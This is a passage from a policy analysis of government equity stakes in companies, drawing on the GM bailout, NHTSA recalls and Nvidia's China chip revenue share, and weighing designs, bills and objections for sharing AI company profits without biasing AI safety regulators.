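But the sample has only 15 countries, and those that kept their shares may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions or less support for competition. The governments' stakes were also usually much larger than 5%. The result may not apply to AI models, because a connection price moves money directly from one company to another, while a safety review has other purposes.

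*Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2003) offers some evidence from China, where state-owned factories had more success than private ones in bargaining down their pollution charges. Factories in financial trouble also had more success, which suggests that regulators may go easy on a weak company whoever owns it.

### The Treasury as GM's largest owner

General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and the government rescued it. The Treasury invested $49.5 billion and owned as much as 60.8% of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013). That gave the government a much stronger reason to protect GM than a 5% stake would give it to protect OpenAI.

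President Obama said he had no interest in running GM. His administration promised to stay out of daily operations and to vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors. But before the rescue was complete, it pushed out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009 and later helped choose the new board.

GM listed its shares in November 2010, and the U.S. Treasury began selling its stake. The Treasury reported that it had about 500 million shares left at the end of that year, so each $1 change in the share price changed the value of its holding by about $500 million. It sold its last shares on December 9, 2013.

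The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) calculates that the Treasury needed an average of more than $45 a share to recover its money but received between $27.50 and $38.32. The loss came to $11.2 billion, including an $826 million claim on the old, bankrupt GM that the Treasury wrote off in March 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers' bill for GM bailout* (2014). Interest and other income reduced the loss to about $10.5 billion.

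The Treasury's willingness to sell at a loss suggests that it cared about more than money. It said its goal had been to save the car industry rather than make a profit, Lincoln Daily News reports. It also had a political reason to sell, since critics mocked the company as "Government Motors".

### Whether regulators were too hard on Toyota

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Transportation Department that oversees car safety, regulated both GM and its competitors during these years. Its officials did not manage the Treasury's shares, but both departments answered to the same president.

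In August 2009, seven weeks after the new GM left bankruptcy, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled about 3.8 million vehicles that fall because floor mats could trap the accelerator. In January 2010 it recalled another 2.3 million because the pedal itself could stick, and it temporarily stopped selling eight models. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told owners in February to stop driving the recalled cars, then said he had misspoken. NHTSA fined Toyota a total of $48.8 million that year for reporting defects too slowly.

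Some people suspected that the government was helping GM by attacking Toyota, its biggest rival. GM did benefit, and it offered discounts to Toyota owners who switched. The suspicion gained some support in February 2011, when NASA engineers working for NHTSA reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous acceleration.

But the floor mats and pedals were real defects, and the fatal crash is enough to explain the timing of the first recall. Toyota admitted in March 2014 that it had misled the public about both problems and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation. By then the government had sold its GM shares, so it had no financial reason to hurt Toyota.

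### Whether regulators were too easy on GM

One of the two main sources of the accusation of favoritism toward GM was a fire in a Chevrolet Volt, the company's new plug-in hybrid. NHTSA crash-tested the car in May 2011, and it caught fire about three weeks later. The public did not learn about the fire until November, and NHTSA opened a formal investigation later that month. House Republicans asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect the government's investment. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, denied it and said engineers had needed time to find the cause. The agency closed the investigation in January 2012 without finding a defect trend, after GM agreed to strengthen the protection around the battery.

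This episode doesn't show that the shares caused the delay, because a cautious engineer and an official protecting GM's share price might both have waited.

A more serious failure involved the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM later paid compensation for 124 deaths.

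| Date | Event | Did the Treasury own GM shares? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | NHTSA officials reject a proposal to investigate airbag failures | No |
| 2010 | NHTSA looks at the data again and finds no trend | Yes |
| December 9, 2013 | The Treasury sells its last shares | Until that day |
| February 2014 | GM begins recalling cars with the faulty switch | No |
| May 2014 | NHTSA fines GM $35 million, the most the law allows | No |
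| September 2015 | GM agrees to pay $900 million to end a criminal investigation | No |

GM, not NHTSA, started the recall, only two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The timing looks suspicious because the Treasury could have lost as much as $1 billion if GM had announced the recall earlier and the share price had fallen by $2. But GM had a separate reason to act around that time. In 2013, an engineer working for a dead driver's family had discovered that GM had quietly changed the switch's design.

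NHTSA also made much the same mistake before and after the government became an owner. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed the failure on poor data, weak analysis and inadequate training. NHTSA staff had overlooked a 2007 Wisconsin police report that linked the switch to the airbags. These problems are enough to explain the 2010 decision, but they don't rule out that the stake influenced it.

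Prosecutors made GM pay less than Toyota, even though GM's defect killed more people than the government had linked to Toyota's in its criminal case. They credited GM with cooperating better. Whether or not that was fair, the Treasury no longer had GM shares to protect when either case was settled. The GM case is fairly reassuring, but it covers only a handful of decisions by one agency. Outsiders could also eventually use crashes, recalls and police reports to check the regulator's work, an advantage that an AI review would lack.

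### How the government came to take a cut of Nvidia's sales

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025). Officials reversed course and began issuing licenses in July.

In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to get the licenses, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. He also called the H20 "obsolete", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025).

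In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's cut to 25%. Caixin Global (2025) reports that similar terms would apply to AMD and Intel. The Commerce Department issues the export licenses and also holds the government's Intel shares, so it would have two financial reasons to approve an Intel sale.

| Period | Government's cut | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | Most the government could have collected |
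|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | 15% of H20 revenue, requested | About $50 million | $7.5 million |
| May to July 2026 | 25% tariff on H200s | Less than $890 million | Less than $223 million |
| August to October 2026 | 25% tariff | $2.4 billion | About $600 million |

The first row may overstate what the government received. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). The $50 million sales figure comes from a summary of Nvidia's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), and no public record confirms that Nvidia paid 15% of it.

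The tariff was a firmer obligation. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had not managed to pass any of the cost on to customers. The last two figures in the table assume that officials charged the tariff on the full sale price.

The Chinese government also limited sales by restricting purchases, partly to build demand for its own chips. In February 2026 Nvidia had a license for a small number of H200s but had not earned anything from it, according to *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that "very few" of the chips had reached China.

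Sales jumped to $2.4 billion the next quarter, but Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips and that its forecast included no more licensed sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The government therefore appears to be earning nothing from Nvidia under the arrangement now, although Nvidia chose to stop shipping and officials had not withdrawn their approval.

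### The legal objection

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because the government based it on the cargo's value instead of the services the exporter used. A payment of 15% of revenue looks vulnerable to the same objection. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. Nvidia warned investors that the demand for payment "may subject us to litigation", according to Capital Brief.

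The H200 arrangement was partly a way around this problem. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, but the licenses require them to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China, which lets the US government charge a 25% tariff on them as imports. *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* (Sri, 2026) reports that officials had been looking for a structure that would not resemble an export tax.

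A court might still decide that a charge on chips imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax. But the exporter is best placed to sue, and Nvidia had little reason to challenge an arrangement that let it back into the Chinese market.

### Whether the money influenced the licenses

A revenue share gives the government no votes and no claim on the rest of Nvidia's business. As with equity, the government gains when the company sells more, but the money depends more directly on each license.

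The sequence of decisions fits the suspicion that the government was selling permission to export. It first blocked a weaker chip, then allowed it for 15%, then allowed a stronger one for 25%. Fortune reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent promoted the first deal as a model for other companies. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

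Other explanations are also plausible. Huang had argued for years that abandoning China would hurt the American technology industry, and some officials agreed that Chinese companies should depend on American chips. Bessent had described the H20 restrictions as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Trump had also told Xi Jinping about the H200 decision, so Kessler may have been trying to deliver what the president had promised.

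The sums were small for the government, too, since even $600 million is about an hour of federal revenue. If money had been the main aim, officials could have earned more by licensing Nvidia's newest chips, which Trump kept off the Chinese market. They also limited H200 shipments to half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers, Dataconomy reports.

The administration did tighten some controls on November 16, 2026, when it barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The decision shows that officials were willing to hurt Nvidia, but it is weak evidence that they ignored the government's 25% cut, because the government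 had not been collecting it on chips that went straight to data centers in Singapore or Malaysia without entering the United States.

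## Ways to share AI profits while limiting the conflict of interest

The government could share in AI profits without holding shares that officials can vote and sell as they like. Each design below weakens some of the biases that ownership creates, but none removes them all.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nonvoting shares | Officials' power to influence the company through votes | The government's gain when the share price rises |
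| Independent trustee | Officials' control over voting and selling | The same gain, from a company everyone can name |
| Fixed selling schedule | Officials' choice of when to sell and, after the last sale, the whole financial interest | A reason to keep the price up until then |
| Equal contributions from all large AI companies | Most of the reason to favor one contributor over another | A reason to favor contributors over newcomers |
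| Broad fund | Nearly all of the interest in any one company | A general interest in high share prices |
| Household accounts | The government's direct interest as an owner | Pressure from voters who own the investments |

### Giving up votes

If OpenAI gave the government nonvoting shares, officials could not use them to choose directors or block a merger. This would also avoid a problem with the Intel deal, in which the government's promise to vote with the board protects directors from other shareholders. But the government would still profit from a higher share price. A government decision that cut OpenAI's March valuation by a tenth would reduce the value of a 5% stake by about $4.3 billion.

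An independent trustee would make it harder for officials to use the shares for political ends. In 2009, after the government had rescued the insurer AIG, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's stake of almost 80% into a trust and chose three trustees to vote the shares. If a trustee had no contact with the officials who review AI models, buyers would also have less reason to suspect that the trustee was selling because of bad news about the company's next model.

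However, a trust that holds only one company's shares cannot be blind, because officials would know that it held OpenAI shares and that the public would get the money.

### Selling on a schedule

Before it takes a stake, the government could also decide how to sell it. In *Evaluating a new tool*, Datta suggests selling the government's shares first when a company goes public, or starting the sale once the company reaches a production target. Outside managers could handle large sales, as they did for the Treasury after the 2008 financial crisis.

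If the government sold a 5% stake in OpenAI in equal blocks every quarter for five years, it would own 2.5% halfway through, and its financial interest in OpenAI's success would shrink at the same rate. But officials would know the date of each sale, which would give them a reason to delay bad news until just after it.

Datta accepts that no schedule can settle every case. If a company misses its targets and needs more money, officials have to choose between selling at a loss and investing again. Selling on a schedule would also end the public's share in AI profits unless the fund invested the proceeds elsewhere.

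### Equal contributions and newcomers

Altman's idea that every leading developer should give the government the same percentage of its shares would reduce favoritism among them. Suppose a regulatory decision moves $10 billion of value from OpenAI to Anthropic. A government that owns 5% of OpenAI alone loses $500 million, but one that owns 5% of both companies breaks even. If the $10 billion goes instead to a start-up in which the government owns no shares, the government loses $500 million in either case.

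Datta sees a similar danger in the Pentagon's stake in MP Materials. A start-up called Niron Magnetics is developing magnets that need no rare earths. Its success could solve the country's supply problem but also lower the value of the Pentagon's shares.

A rule that made newcomers contribute once they reached a certain size would narrow this gap but not close it, because companies below the threshold would still be exempt. Owning part of every large developer also creates a new bias, because a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit their customers but hurt an owner of both.

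### A broad fund or household accounts

A fund that owned a small piece of every large American company would depend much less on OpenAI's value. If OpenAI made up 1% of a $42.6 billion fund, a 2% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the fund about $8.5 million. An equally large fund that held only OpenAI shares would lose $852 million. The broad fund would also own companies that AI might harm, so the government would have less reason to favor the AI industry. But the government would still gain when share prices rose in general, and AI companies could make up a large part of the market. The public would also get a smaller share of any gains specific to AI.

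According to Semafor, Altman had in mind a hybrid of Alaska's oil fund and the Trump accounts for children, which can hold only index funds. Families and others can together contribute up to $5,000 a year per child, but gifts from charities and governments to large groups of children do not count toward that limit, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025).

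Donors have already tried to give company shares. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 the computer executive Michael Dell praised SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, for "gifting SpaceX shares" to 2 million children's accounts. Because the accounts must be invested in index funds, someone would presumably have to sell the shares and invest the cash.

Household accounts have a clear advantage over a federal fund, because the government doesn't own the shares and officials cannot sell or vote them. In an index fund, the fund's manager usually votes the shares. But if Congress let the accounts hold AI shares directly, millions of parents could lose money when a regulator delayed a model, and they might complain to their representatives. Index funds would weaken that pressure by spreading each account's money across many companies.

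### Separating the owner from the regulator

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, has published guidelines for governments that own companies. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015) calls for a "clear separation" between ownership and other government functions, especially market regulation and policymaking. Without that separation, the state becomes both "a major market player and an arbitrator". The guidelines also advise governments to put ownership in a single body and keep that body separate from agencies that buy from the company.

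The US government's stakes fit this advice poorly. Four agencies hold them, and the FAA wants a stake in its own supplier. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and runs the center that tests AI models, so it would be an especially bad choice to hold OpenAI's shares.

The guidelines are not binding, and they cover minority stakes only where the state controls the company. They would not cover a 5% stake in OpenAI, but they might cover U.S. Steel because the government holds a veto over it. Their reasoning applies to smaller stakes too, because a regulator can favor a company it does not control.

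Putting the shares in a separate agency would keep the people who review AI models from managing the investment, but the president would usually still appoint the heads of both agencies. Making the regulator legally independent would probably help more, as the study of European telephone companies suggests.

### Oversight of the 2008 bank rescue

The 2008 bank rescue had much stronger oversight than the government's current stakes do. Congress created a special inspector general, who could investigate fraud and reported every quarter, and a five-member congressional panel, which reported every month. It also required the Government Accountability Office to report at least every 60 days.

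These watchdogs could expose problems but could not make the Treasury fix them. The first inspector general, Neil Barofsky, urged the Treasury to make banks report how they used the rescue money, but it initially refused. His office then surveyed 364 recipients and showed that banks could give useful answers. When he left in 2011, Barofsky wrote in the New York Times that the Treasury had failed to give homeowners the help it promised and that the largest banks had grown larger.

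The government's goals were also unclear, and better reporting could not make up for that. The economist Lenore Palladino, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, notes that officials negotiated the rescue deals one by one, with no consistent policy on how the government should behave as a shareholder.

Similar oversight could still be useful for AI because the government's tests of new models are classified. Auditors with security clearances could compare how long each company waited for approval and what the tests found. If companies that had given the government shares got faster approval for equally risky models, the auditors could tell Congress.

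### What the Sanders bill would do

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public far more of the AI industry than OpenAI has discussed, and would give the government votes as well. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets these terms:

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Levy | Each company issues enough new shares for the fund to own 50% of every class of its stock |
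| Later share issues | The company issues matching shares to the fund, even when the others go to employees |
| Companies covered | Those with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robotics |
| Mixed businesses | They must separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days |
| Votes | A seven-member commission casts them and publishes its record every quarter |
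| Board seats | As many as the fund's shares can elect |
| Use of the money | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, for payments to the public and needs such as health care, education and housing |
| Bailouts | The fund's money cannot rescue a failing company |

The definition extends well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. It would cover Nvidia, and probably Intel, because Intel sells processors for AI data centers.

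A company with 1,000 shares would have to issue 1,000 more to the fund, so the OpenAI foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%. A start-up with $199 million of AI revenue would owe nothing, but if its revenue grew by $2 million, it would cross the $200 million threshold and its owners would lose half the company.

The rule on later share issues would make this a continuing cost, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If a company worth $800 billion raised $20 billion from new investors, the fund's half would grow from $400 billion to $410 billion. The existing private owners would bear that $10 billion cost, and OpenAI would find it even harder to raise money.

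The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that the bill would also override company rules that normally let boards or shareholders approve new shares.

The promised payments are less certain than the levy. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money and decide how much to send to households. Sanders said the cash would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying out 5% of his projected $7 trillion fund from dividends alone would require the companies to distribute $700 billion a year, because other shareholders would receive half of every dividend.

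*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, asserts that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if their value fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still lose as much as all the other shareholders combined, and the yearly payments would shrink.

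### Why Sanders wants control

Most of the designs above try to keep the government from running AI companies, but Sanders wants it to have that power because he thinks a few executives and investors are making decisions that affect everyone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that votes and board seats would let the government block harmful decisions, and he told reporters the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no".

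With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could often win a majority of the votes cast, since some shareholders never vote. Special founder shares would not prevent this, because the fund would own half of those too.

Critics see a conflict of interest because they expect an owner to want higher profits. The bill is meant to change the owner's goals by directing the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competitors.

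These rules address part of the objection. A commission that followed them could support a costly delay to a dangerous model, which an ordinary investor might oppose. But voters who expected $1,000 a year would still want the companies to make money, and staying solvent is one of the commission's goals.

The bill also leaves room for political control. The president would choose all seven commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Courts might strike down that protection, since the Supreme Court rejected similar protections for the heads of two other agencies in 2020 and 2021.

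The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

### Taxes and universal accounts

Taxes could raise money for the public without making the government a shareholder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. A tax on profits avoids most of the favoritism that shares can cause, but it raises little from companies that are losing money.

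A levy on AI use would bring in cash even from unprofitable companies. In its June framework for economic policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions but does not yet endorse levies based on revenue, computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Stakes of 5% in OpenAI and Anthropic might pay out $6.9 billion a year at the companies' latest valuations. A 5% levy would need $138 billion of AI revenue a year to raise the same amount.

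A usage levy would create its own bias, because the government would earn more when people used more AI. It would also be hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own computers, so officials might prefer closed models, much as they might if the government owned shares in the companies that sell them.

Anthropic supports universal capital accounts. It would make the existing children's accounts permanent and gradually extend them to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move to a new job. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes letting them hold a wider range of investments.

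Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for someone who lost a job next year, so it wants to combine them with unemployment insurance and other income support. The $580 per child that a 5% stake in OpenAI could have funded in March would grow to about $1,650 over 18 years at a 6% annual return.

The Sanders bill names Anthropic among the industry leaders that support an AI wealth fund. But in the June framework, Anthropic lists such funds only among ideas that may become necessary if unemployment exceeds historical peaks.

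### What Democrats might do with the stakes

Some Democrats want to use Trump's approach for their own goals. *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (Schatz, 2026) reports that former Biden officials are among those encouraging the party to explore equity stakes with more safeguards and coordination. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported in October that progressives were already considering how to handle the stakes, with the 2028 election in mind. Their priorities include clean energy and energy infrastructure, according to *Democrats May Use Trump's Economic Playbook* (Political Wire, 2026).

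Democrats had not settled on a plan by mid-November. International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026) describes a split between those who see potential in the government's stakes and those who question how Trump negotiated them and which companies benefit.

Palladino argues that the government should hold voting shares for as long as they serve the public interest, and that its directors should have a legal duty to that interest. If the Treasury had kept its General Motors shares, she argues, it could have pressed the company to invest more in electric cars instead of spending $10 billion on its own stock in 2023. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

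A Democratic president would inherit less power than this vision requires. The Intel contract would still restrict how the government votes its shares. The veto over U.S. Steel would be more useful because a Democrat could use it to protect union jobs, but they would then face the same accusation of political interference that Trump has faced.

### Libertarian objections

Libertarians want the government to sell its stakes rather than manage them better. In *Donald J. Trump*, Cato Institute analyst DeHaven (2026) accuses Republicans of supporting the president as he takes over "the means of production". Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reports DeHaven's argument that the government cannot be neutral toward AI companies it owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them.

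He also rejects Sanders's comparison with oil funds. Alaska and Norway invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on the profits. That argument may justify paying the people whose work the companies used, but it is a weaker reason to pay only Americans, since writers and programmers all over the world produced the training data.

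DeHaven's point about neutrality is a strong objection to a large stake in one company but a weaker one to a broad fund, whose managers would gain little from helping OpenAI. Sanders notes that public pension funds already own hundreds of billions of dollars of company stock. But state and local governments run those funds, while federal officials review AI models, so the pension funds' record is weak evidence about a federal AI fund.

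Selling everything would also take time. At the early December price, the government would have to find buyers for up to $25.9 billion of Intel shares, and a rushed sale could push the price down. The government could not sell the U.S. Steel veto to an investor, so officials would have to give it up instead.
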